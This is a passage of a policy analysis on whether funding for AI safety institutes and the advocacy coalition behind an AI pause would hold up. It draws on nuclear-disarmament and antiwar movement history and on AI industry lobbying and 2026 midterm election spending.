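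CAISI's funding hardly changed. For 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. That was the same ceiling as in 2024, so it was worth slightly less after inflation. Estimates of CAISI's whole budget are higher, at $11 million from NIST and $15 million from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

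IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the administration's AI plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put the centre into law, says it would need close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

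With a gap this large, the starting budget matters more than the rate of decay. If IFP is right and a pause lasts ten years, a constant $11 million a year would cover only 1.3 years of CAISI's work. A budget that started at $84 million and halved every nine years would cover about seven. IFP estimated the cost of the centre's present duties, and its duties during a pause would probably cost more. But a legislature that had to choose would do better to fund the centre fully at the start than to guarantee it a small sum indefinitely.

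### Whether the scares of 2026 reversed the retreat

On 24 October the British government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, more than the institute's founding sum. The package, set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), also includes £165 million for defence against biological threats, £100 million of it for a new laboratory. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. The yearly increase for the institute depends on the timetable. Spread over four years, the £120 million would add £30 million a year.

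The government's language changed too. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could advance faster than humans' ability to control it and called for a G20 agreement in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

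Although the institute has more money, it still cannot compel companies to hand over their models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. In September, at the height of the alarm, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

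The American evidence is less clear. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. The same request would cut NIST as a whole by 28%, excluding projects that individual members of Congress had added, so the administration was protecting the centre. But Gates and Szakal presented these figures in June, the same month that the House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The industry's warnings came in September, so they can't explain either the budget request or the bill's progress.

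The larger budget would not reverse the change of task. The request's first purpose is to speed up innovation and the adoption of American AI around the world, in the interest of "marketplace dominance". Its second is testing, for which it names cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models as subjects, but not loss of control, the danger behind most proposals for a pause.

Congress has not settled the amount either. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $1.1 billion for NIST, well above the request. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that final levels are still under negotiation and that the government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Three months after the warnings, the scare had not led to a larger budget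 for the American institute.

### Private money and its exposure to a pause

Governments pay for only part of AI safety work. AI developers employ their own safety teams, and foundations and individual donors support most of the independent research groups. Much of the donors' wealth comes from AI companies. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and long the largest foundation in the field, mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major donor, also invested early in Anthropic. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. OpenAI's non-profit parent held about 26% of the company after its restructuring in October 2025.

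A pause would threaten this money because investors value AI companies mainly for what they expect future models to earn. If a government prohibited those models for several years, the companies' shares would probably fall, and the donors' wealth with them. A foundation that gives away a fixed percentage of its assets each year would cut its grants by s × d, where s is the share of its assets in AI companies and d is the fall in their value. If their value fell by 50%, a foundation with 60% of its assets in AI companies would give 30% less, and one with 10% would give 5% less.

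The effect could be larger for donors who hold shares in private companies, since they can give cash only when they find a buyer. After a pause began, buyers might disappear for a year or two, and donors would then postpone their pledges even if the shares eventually recovered. Foundations that base their grants on their average assets over several years would cut more gradually, which would give research groups time to look for other support.

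AI companies might cut their safety teams if investors withdrew during a pause. Customers would go on paying for existing models, and a company that stopped training would save one of its largest costs. But many developers depend on new investment and have committed to years of payments for data centres. Without that investment, managers would look for savings, and a safety team brings in no revenue. A fall in AI shares large enough to drive investors away would probably also reduce tax receipts, so finance ministries might cut funding for safety institutes in the same year.

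Preparation could also grow, because a pause on training would free up skilled people and chips. Suppose a developer has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 100 work on safety and 600 on training new models. If it halved the safety team, moving 50 of the 600, about 8%, would make up the loss. Moving 150, a quarter, would bring the team to 200, twice its original size. Not everyone who trains models would be good at alignment research, but safety is such a small part of most developers that modest transfers would make a big difference.

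Anthropic's staff transfers during its six-week delay are some evidence for this, but its managers knew training would soon resume. A company facing a ten-year halt would have little reason to keep hundreds of expensive researchers, and the best might leave for other industries. Transfers are therefore most likely in a short pause, or in a long one whose end depends on safety results the company can help produce.

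Developers can also donate model credits. The new British biosecurity laboratory is to receive up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside £100 million from the government. Credits would cost companies less to give during a pause, when they had spare chips, and would suit research that needs a lot of computing. However, credits cannot pay salaries, and a company can decline to renew them.

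Private funding would probably become less independent as a result. Research groups outside the developers would lose donations and have no idle staff to reassign, while the developers could enlarge their own teams. More of the remaining work would then happen inside companies that stand to gain from ending the pause. A government could offset this with grants to outside researchers if it had set the money aside before share prices fell.

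### Signs of abolition, shrinkage and a changed task

Outright abolition seems the least likely of these outcomes and the easiest to foresee. The first sign is usually a budget request with no money for the programme. NIST's 2027 request proposes nothing for a programme that advises small manufacturers, which received $175 million in 2026. The House bill restored the full amount. That programme has centres in every state and clients who would miss it, whereas CAISI has few defenders outside Washington. CAISI also has no law of its own, so an administration could dissolve it without asking Congress. Obernolte's bill would provide such a law. Unfilled senior posts and a plan to merge the institute into another agency would also be warning signs.

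When an institute survives on a smaller budget, the decline is harder to notice because the published figure may not fall. Analysts should adjust the figure for inflation and compare it with an estimate of what the work costs, as IFP has done for CAISI. They should also separate the regular budget from emergency money. If most of an institute's funds came from a one-off law passed after an accident, the money would probably run out within a few years, and the institute would probably then struggle to keep good staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call such staff the British institute's most critical asset, and they already work there for less than they could earn in industry. Another sign of a shrinking budget is that officials use money from an old scare to pay for the response to a new one, as happened with Zika.

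An organization's task can change even as its budget grows, and a pause makes this more likely. The British institute's main work is testing frontier models before release, and during a pause there would be few or none to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri already want it to do more of other things, such as researching verification and helping British companies that sell AI testing. Research on verification would be valuable preparation for the end of a pause, but helping those companies might benefit the economy without bringing a safe restart any closer.

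When an institute is renamed, the purposes listed in its budget request are a better guide to its priorities than the new name, and the division of staff time is better still. An institute could publish each year how many of its people work on loss of control, on verification and on other subjects. If the first two numbers fell while the total rose, preparation would be shrinking even as the institute grew.

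## Judging whether the advocacy coalition will hold together

Officials would find it harder to cut a safety institute's budget or change its task if people outside government objected. During an AI pause, most of those people would be the campaigners who had fought for the pause. But movements often lose members, donors and activity after a victory or when a threat seems to pass, a decline sociologists call demobilization.

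An advocacy coalition can weaken after it wins a pause because members think the job is done and donors look for a cause that needs them more. Campaigners also hesitate to criticize allies who have won office. Groups that agreed on what to stop may find that they want different things afterwards.

Much of the evidence comes from the history of campaigns against nuclear weapons, which the sociologist David Meyer reviews in *How to Save the World*. He argues that explanations based on fatigue, such as Downs's, leave out the role of governments. In his account, protest declines once political institutions seem able to manage a problem, even if they haven't solved it, so concessions make it harder to keep people protesting. A pause would be an unusually large concession because it would give campaigners what they had demanded.

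### The test-ban treaty of 1963

On 24 September 1963 the US Senate ratified a treaty that ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. Campaigners had warned for years about radioactive fallout. Their most important organization, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), had drawn thousands to a rally at Madison Square Garden in 1960.

*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how quickly the campaign faded. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the union disbanded. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did, and the issue soon dropped off the list of urgent problems.

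The fall from 64% to 16% means that concern halved twice. If the fall began in 1959, each halving took three years. If it began only with the treaty, which seems more likely given the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, each took about a year. These rates match the two ends of the planning range suggested above for attention to AI.

The danger remained. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, although the earlier period includes the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Both superpowers also kept building more advanced weapons.

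Boyer gives five reasons for the apathy. Treaties made the risk seem smaller, and once the tests moved underground there was little to see. Hopes for cheap nuclear power made the atom seem less threatening. Nuclear strategy became a specialty for experts, whose theory of deterrence was reassuring. Finally, activists turned their energy to the Vietnam War and the new student left.

Most voters could tell whether a government had stopped atmospheric nuclear tests, and they could probably tell whether AI companies had stopped releasing new models. But few could judge whether preparation such as alignment research was on schedule, so they would have to trust specialists, as most Americans did with nuclear strategy.

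Vietnam makes it hard to say how much of the decline the treaty caused. In a 1969 Gallup poll that asked for the two or three most important national problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% nuclear war. SANE's board had moved disarmament down to item 9 on its agenda by July 1966. But the Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the war's major escalation in February 1965. A few students had switched to Vietnam as early as the autumn of 1963, so the war had some effect, but the treaty and the thaw in the Cold War probably explain most of the early losses.

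SANE's leaders also disagreed about whether to join the radical wing of the antiwar movement or keep working on disarmament. The dispute was at its worst in 1967, when the executive director and a founding co-chairman resigned. Two years later the organization dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

### The nuclear freeze

The next large campaign, for a nuclear freeze, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that nearly a million people joined its New York rally on 12 June 1982. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine state referendums and rejected it in only one. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils had endorsed it.

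The campaign's decline began before the arms talks of the mid-1980s, which historians often connect with it. According to Wittner, press coverage fell rapidly after 1983, and President Reagan's re-election in 1984 further slowed the movement. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who made the major agreements possible, took power only in March 1985. Until then Reagan had changed his language more than his policy. From April 1982 he said repeatedly that nobody could win a nuclear war, while the military budget kept growing and NATO put new missiles in Europe.

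People evidently kept their views after they stopped marching for a nuclear freeze. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% support for a freeze, about the same as in 1982. Support for higher military spending fell from 61% in 1981 to 16% in 1985, according to The Nation's *Remembering June 12*. A campaign for an AI pause could therefore shrink while polls still showed strong support, perhaps as soon as a president promised talks.

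The freeze also provides some evidence against pessimism, because the largest achievements came after the movement had passed its peak. By the early 1990s both superpowers had stopped testing and had begun to reduce their arsenals. Wittner gives the movement much of the credit, since it had put pressure on Reagan and influenced Gorbachev's thinking, though an AI pause can't count on a leader like Gorbachev. Meyer points out that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, independent since 1961, also employed trained officials who kept the subject on the government's agenda when the public was paying little attention.

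### The movement against the Iraq war

The best data on demobilization come from the American protests against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. For *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas collected 5,398 surveys from demonstrators at 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009. They asked demonstrators about their party, which organizations they belonged to, why they came and what they thought of the war. According to a University of Michigan press release, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), they also interviewed 40 movement leaders and observed lobbying days, vigils and planning meetings.

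The largest protest, on 27 January 2007, drew more than 100,000 people by the researchers' count. By October 2009 protests were drawing only hundreds, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Econlib (2011). Barack Obama's election in between was a win for the movement, but he kept troops in Iraq and sent more to Afghanistan.

Democrats fell from 37% of antiwar protesters in January 2009 to 19% that November, while members of third parties rose from 16% to 34%. Heaney and Rojas concluded that many Democrats had been marching against a Republican government as much as against the wars, and stopped when their own party took power.

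However, the departure of Democrats can't directly account for the whole collapse. Their share of the crowd fell from about 50% to 20% over the full three years. If a 2007 crowd of 100 had lost only Democrats, the 50 other marchers would have made up 80% of a later crowd of about 63. That is a drop of just over a third, while turnout fell by more than 99%. Comparing the biggest march with ordinary protests exaggerates the decline, but most of the marchers who weren't Democrats must have left too.

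Heaney and Rojas offer a partial explanation. When Democrats withdrew, the movement's broadest coalition fell apart, leaving smaller and more radical groups to organize on their own. In a later book, *Social Movements in a Polarized America* (2015), they also mention burnout and the shortage of money after the financial crisis. Democratic donors and legislators helped lead the retreat. A movement can therefore lose far more than the members who leave first if those members fund it and hold its coalitions together.

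After Democrats won Congress in 2006, antiwar leaders stopped sponsoring lobbying days just when they were best placed to influence it, according to a passage of the book quoted in ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship*. AI campaigners face a similar risk. Democrats are about to take control of Congress again and are more worried about AI than Republicans are, so the pause could become a Democratic cause. If a Democrat then won the presidency in 2028, most supporters could leave the movement, whatever the new president did about AI.

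Staying away from parties may not solve this problem. Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement*, a review of the book, notes that Heaney and Rojas also studied the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street. The Tea Party was the closest of the three movements to a political party and had the most success. It also found rich donors easily because it wanted to keep their taxes down. A pause campaign probably needs allies in both parties, so that supporters don't think the work is done when either one wins.

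### What survives a decline

A movement can survive demobilization. In 1989 the sociologist Verta Taylor used the term "abeyance" for periods when a small core preserves a movement's skills and networks until the next opportunity to mobilize. She was studying American feminists who stayed active when their movement had little support, before its revival in the 1960s.

The test-ban campaign partly fits this description. SANE survived its split and a financial crisis in the 1970s, and had 100,000 members by 1984, according to EBSCO. In 1987 it merged with the freeze campaign to form what is now Peace Action, which Wittner described more than two decades later as the largest grassroots disarmament group in the country. The freeze campaign left a lasting organization, as did the women's suffrage campaign, whose largest association became the League of Women Voters.

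Some organizations adapt to victory better than others. *The pitfalls of winning* (2010) compares two American suffrage organizations between 1910 and 1930, using their own periodicals. Its main finding is that internal dynamics affect how an organization responds to a friendlier or more hostile climate, and that single-issue organizations respond more quickly. In *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* (2008), Heaney and Rojas found that when one antiwar coalition dissolved, ties between the former partners weakened, but older networks limited the damage.

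A movement's abeyance could outlast an AI pause. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* recounts that anti-nuclear groups revived in the late 1970s, when accidents at power plants and a renewed Cold War brought back old fears. That was about 15 years after the treaty, so on the same schedule a ten-year pause would end before the revival, with no mass movement having supported the preparation.

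In the meantime, a small core could still read budget requests, testify at hearings and tell reporters when an institute missed a deadline. Twenty people at $200,000 each per year, including office costs, would cost $4 million a year, or $40 million over ten years. The ten-year total is about half of what IFP thinks CAISI needs for a single year. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that donors could pay for the core in advance, before a pause reduced the value of their AI shares.

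The core would also have to persuade its supporters that they had achieved something. Meyer advises movements to claim modest results as victories, something they often fail to do. The peace activist David Cortright recalls that when American troops left Iraq, few activists paid much attention or recognized their own part in it.

### The AI coalition and Leicht's objection

The movement for an AI pause is broader than the test-ban campaign was. It includes people worried about jobs, power bills, children, the environment and the wealth of technology companies, as well as those who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Its allies in Congress come from both the left and the right. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt data-centre construction, Senator Hawley, a Republican, expressed sympathy with their concerns.

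A week later, Anton Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that people who care mainly about catastrophe should not want this coalition to succeed. He writes on AI policy and favours transparency rules and independent audits over a pause.

He argues that ideas shared by the populist left and right rarely attract 60 senators, so a pause could pass only if nearly every group with a complaint about AI joined in. Most of those groups have larger constituencies and stronger lobbies than safety advocates do. When the drafters had to make trade-offs, they would drop the safety provisions first. The law might stop data centres but omit an export ban, or restrict products but leave companies free to develop more powerful systems internally.

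Leicht also expects legislators to hurry, because they would want a victory before the presidential primaries. A national moratorium is far quicker to arrange than a treaty, so they would probably pass the moratorium and promise to deal with the rest later. Leicht thinks such a pause would be worse than none, because chips, money and researchers would move abroad and development would resume in countries where American voters had no influence.

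A supporter of a pause published a detailed reply, arguing that an anti-AI movement was forming anyway, so safety advocates should join it and try to steer it. Leicht's fear would come true only if safety advocates were strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to affect its contents, which seemed unlikely to the writer. The writer also expected national-security officials to resist a pause by the United States alone, and the president to veto it or negotiate an international one. Some safety advocates would accept even a moratorium only on data centres, because it would delay AI development.

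Leicht agreed that the movement would grow with or without them, but doubted that they could steer it as precisely as a safe pause required. He also thought the critic was counting on an equally unlikely movement, one strong enough to pass a pause but too weak to stop officials from delaying it through years of negotiation.

Events since March have weakened part of Leicht's case. He observed that moderate Democrats had rejected the Sanders bill outright, and that a recent proposal by Senator Slotkin hardly seemed to concern the same problem. In December Slotkin, a moderate, called for a pause, along with limits on chip exports of the kind Leicht expected a coalition to drop. But this is one senator's proposal, and the bargaining he described has not begun.

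His point about trade-offs seems stronger for a treaty than for preparation. A treaty would delay the victory other partners wanted, while a testing budget of $84 million would require them to give up almost nothing. A trade union or a parents' group has no obvious reason to oppose it. Safety advocates could probably get such money into a pause bill if they asked early. Keeping the funding in later years would be harder, because their partners would have no particular reason to defend it.

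### Which partners would leave

The partners' actions after a pause was enacted would depend on what they had wanted from it. No one has surveyed them about this, so these are judgments based on their aims and on the earlier cases. The table assumes a pause on training new frontier models, with existing products still on sale.

| Main worry | What might satisfy the partner | Likely course during a pause |
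|---|---|---|
| Power bills and local building | Rules on who pays for electricity, or a halt to construction | Leaves early if construction stops; otherwise keeps fighting data centres |
| Children | Safety rules for chatbots | Turns to a separate bill on existing products |
| Jobs | Protection from layoffs, or a replacement income | Stays active, but campaigns about employers |
| Concentrated wealth | Taxes and competition law | Turns to those campaigns |
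| Catastrophe | Good evidence that people can control more powerful systems | Stays, but divides over whether to restart |

Opponents of data centres would probably leave the coalition first, because they have the most concrete demand and a government can meet it without doing anything about AI safety. Child-safety groups might follow once they had a law on chatbots. Companies could speed up both departures by offering concessions, and Leicht notes that competition has already pushed them to respond to some complaints about children and energy use. Worries about jobs would probably last longer.

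Partners who left could come back for a fight over repeal. Leicht observes that the same broad coalition worked well against federal attempts to override state AI laws, because it's easy to rally people to stop something. Defending a pause against repeal would be similar. Unions, parents and local campaigners could all oppose lifting it for their own reasons, without agreeing on anything else.

Preparation requires agreement on what to build, and most of these partners have no view on how to test an AI system for loss of control. The coalition could therefore be quite good at preserving the moratorium but of little use in preparation. That would raise the chance of one of the four outcomes described at the start, in which everyone obeys the moratorium but preparation stalls.

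Even the people most worried about catastrophe might not all push for preparation. Some want time to make superintelligence safe and then build it. Others want it never to be built, and they could see a finished set of safety tests as permission to restart. That would give them a reason to argue that the tests were never good enough, and perhaps to oppose funding them. The two groups could campaign together for a pause, but they would oppose each other once the first tests were ready.

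## Weighing industry opposition against a diffuse public interest

The partners in a pause coalition might lose interest one by one, but the companies under the pause would have a reason to fight it for as long as it lasted. These companies are a concentrated interest, a small group whose members each have enough at stake to make organizing worthwhile. The public is a diffuse constituency, a large group whose members rarely organize to defend a policy that benefits them all.

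### Who organizes, and when they win

The economist Mancur Olson explained this difference in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a policy, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Suppose a campaign costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and one member receives a share F of that value. That member will pay for the campaign alone if F × V is greater than C. For one of four large companies, F might be a quarter, and the condition is easy to meet. For one of a hundred million households, F is almost zero, so nobody pays, even if V is much larger than C.

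A pause that prevented a catastrophe would be worth a great deal to each person. But Olson's difficulty remains, because one person's donation would hardly change the odds. He thought large groups could overcome it by offering members benefits that outsiders can't get, such as a professional association's journal or insurance. A campaign for AI safety has few such benefits to offer.

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, added the other side of the ledger. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) he sorted policies by who pays and who gains:

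| | A few pay | Many pay |
|---|---|---|
| A few gain | Interest-group politics: two organized sides bargain | Client politics: the beneficiaries quietly get their way |
| Many gain | Entrepreneurial politics: a skilled leader has to rouse the public | Majoritarian politics: the outcome depends on what most people think the policy is worth |

A pause mostly fits Wilson's category of entrepreneurial politics, since it burdens a few companies and benefits everyone. His examples included car safety, where Ralph Nader used a scandal to defeat the manufacturers. The preparation is majoritarian, because taxpayers would fund it and the whole public would benefit, and few people would have strong feelings about it either way. This helps explain how a pause could hold while preparation stalled.

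Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines when business gets its way by comparing the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually won while voters ignored the subject, because politicians relied on managers' expertise and left the details to committees where business was well represented. When an issue became prominent, as executive pay did, politicians had more to gain by siding with voters. Officials would probably write most of a pause's detailed rules after public attention had faded, when business usually wins.

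In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened after enactment to six American reforms that served the general public and had no powerful group behind them. In his account, such reforms last if they break up the old arrangement of interests and create new interests that depend on them.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which experts admired, removed tax breaks for the few to lower rates for the many. But by 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which hindered or reversed the reform, according to Kamarck's review, *Reinventing Reform*. The groups that wanted tax breaks were still there, and Congress could still grant them. Even George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the law passed, pushed for new corporate loopholes as president, as Patashnik and Zelizer note in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*.

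Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the reform has lasted. Congress ended federal control of fares and routes and later closed the agency that had set them, so airlines that wanted the old protection had no agency to ask for it. New and expanding airlines had built their business on competition. Congress also bought off some opponents with subsidies for regional services. *Creating Competitive Markets* (Landy and Levin, 2007) concludes from cases like this one that abolishing an intrusive agency can help a powerful new coalition form around the reform.

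A pause would look more like the tax reform. The developers would keep their staff, chips and lobbyists, and Congress could change the rules at any time. Patashnik and Zelizer write that a law can be undone by repealing it, denying it resources, or passing later laws that make it irrelevant. They cite a finding that laws last longer in their original form when one party controls both Congress and the White House. If the new Democratic Congress passed a pause and President Trump signed it, the law would not have that advantage.

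### What a campaign would cost one company

Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together they planned to spend up to about $740 billion, an average of $185 billion per firm. A $100 million political campaign would equal about 0.05% of that average.

Suppose a pause would cost that firm a tenth of its plan, or $18.5 billion. The firm would gain from funding the whole $100 million campaign by itself if that reduced the chance of a pause by a little over half a percentage point. Split among some 270 million American adults, $100 million is 37 cents each, but no one person's 37 cents would change the outcome.

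Spending plans are only a rough measure of what a pause would cost, and in some respects they exaggerate the loss. They include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and the new data centres could still run existing models. A company that stopped training could also cancel some of its orders.

They also leave out the profits companies expect from future models, which may be the larger part. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, while the entire American AI market had revenue of about $41 billion in 2025, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). If a pause reduced one of these valuations by 10%, that company's shareholders would lose about $100 billion, more than five times the loss in the example.

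### What the companies spend

Companies spend far less on politics than these stakes would justify, though the sums are rising quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). At that rate the three would spend $30 million a year, more than seven times the cost of the 20-person campaign core imagined in the last section. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These totals cover all of each company's lobbying, so only part of the money concerns AI safety.

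The younger companies account for most of the growth. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. Lobbyists and political experts thought the industry was building a more permanent presence in Washington, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. The staff of a permanent office can keep lobbying throughout a long pause, even after voters and journalists have moved on.

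Election money is larger. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterms. The money went to non-profit groups that don't have to name their donors and to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

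Two networks with opposite aims dominated that spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections, as Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

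By late June, groups that favoured AI safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on elections and their opponents $22 million, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. An AI safety campaigner told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but this was not true of election spending. However, much of the money for safeguards came from a developer and its staff, and people who support safeguards do not necessarily support a pause.

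### What the midterms showed

The two networks backed opposing sides in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of large AI models. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same AI regulation. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, so the AI money may have made no difference.

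Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. If so, its main effect would be to discourage legislators from proposing bills, which would not appear in election results. It did not deter at least one politician, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PACs and won his June race for the state senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

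In November the AI industry lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Super PACs spent $4.8 million, by Sataua's figures, to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day.

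The wider results also look bad for AI groups. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, lists the competitive races that had been decided by the morning after the vote. In eight of them, AI groups had spent on only one side, and that side lost six. White's figures for these eight races add up to about $7.1 million spent on losers and $1.8 million on winners.

But all six losers were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Some had support from the camp that wants safeguards, so voters were not simply punishing opponents of regulation. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) describes other losses by billionaire-backed candidates and by billionaires who ran for office. Party affiliation and a general dislike of big money could explain most of the losses, even if AI as an issue had no effect.

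The ballot measures are better evidence about AI itself, because voters were deciding on data centres directly and the measures had no party label. The results show that local opposition is strong enough to decide a vote, but not how the same people would vote on alignment research or a limit on training runs.

The midterms are also weak evidence about influence over legislation. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Sledge, and Leading the Future put most of its autumn money into safe seats. Cryptocurrency groups used this tactic first, and White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that giving small sums to near-certain winners rewards loyalty and raises a group's success rate. The main crypto network's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive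 ones.

Spending on a safe congressional seat doesn't change who wins, but it may get a lobbyist a meeting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and he seems to have been right about elections. Culpepper's work suggests that companies have more success in committee rooms and agency consultations, which the midterms did not test. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and the companies' lobbying budgets are growing.

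### Companies that might accept a pause

Olson's reasoning counts most against a pause if the whole industry opposes it, but the industry is divided. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for slower development, although Anthropic's Amodei rejects an outright stop. OpenAI's president, however, helps fund the network that wants light regulation.

A leading developer might gain from a freeze, because its rivals could not overtake it and it could keep selling its existing models. In a hypothetical case, a company earns $40 billion a year and spends $25 billion of that on training successors. A freeze would immediately start saving it $25 billion a year, while the cost of lost growth would come later. Such a company could benefit from a short freeze even if a ten-year halt would ruin it.

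Chip makers have less to gain from a pause. Running existing models takes many chips, but orders would probably fall if nobody was training new ones. Venture investors often own shares in younger companies that hope to catch up, and a pause would keep those companies behind. Foreign developers could complain to their own governments, as American exporters did about Europe's rules on genetically modified crops. A pause would therefore probably lead to a fight between organized groups, with a few companies on the public's side. That is better for the public than Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, in which it has to rely on a leader and a scandal.

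However, the companies on the public's side would be awkward allies. A developer that profited from a freeze would defend the moratorium, but it would have no reason to hurry the preparation and might prefer to see it never completed. A developer that lost money would want the pause to end, and if the restart depended on finished safety work, it would have as much reason to lobby for easy tests as to help with the work.

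Public opinion would restrain both kinds of company as long as the choice was visible to voters. Because 64% of Americans say that AI is developing too fast, a member of Congress who voted to end a pause could expect the next opponent to campaign on that vote. Most voters would never hear about a higher limit on computing power, an exemption for research runs, or a year's delay in writing the test rules. Industry opposition would probably concentrate on changes of this kind, each too small to attract attention, like the thousands of amendments to the 1986 tax reform.

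Companies don't always win disputes over obscure rules. Kamarck helped set up a federal commission on aviation safety after an airliner crashed off Long Island in 1996. The commission called for substantial changes to safety regulations, which both the airlines and the regulator resisted. Kamarck left government expecting little, but ten years later a New York Times article reported that flying had become much safer and gave the commission some of the credit. This is an insider's account of a success, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes, but it suggests that technical work can continue without public pressure when companies also lose money from failure.

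### Whether the people who do the work would defend it

Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, advise analysts to ask whether a policy will create supporters after it passes. For preparation, the obvious candidates are the people it would employ: evaluators who test models, auditors who check companies' safety claims, and safety researchers.

By Olson's reasoning, their small number would be an advantage. Suppose the government spent the $84 million a year that IFP thinks CAISI needs on contracts with 20 organizations. Each would receive $4.2 million on average, enough to make hiring a lobbyist worthwhile. The same budget would cost each American adult about 31 cents, too little for anyone to campaign against it. In Wilson's terms, this would move preparation from majoritarian to client politics, where small groups usually do well.

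Twenty contractors would still be weak beside an industry that spends millions of dollars every quarter. Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, did better because it had millions of beneficiaries who voted. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Johnson was confident these beneficiaries would mobilize to protect it. Evaluators can't call on that many voters, but testing centres in many states would give them some of the protection that the public-health grants have.

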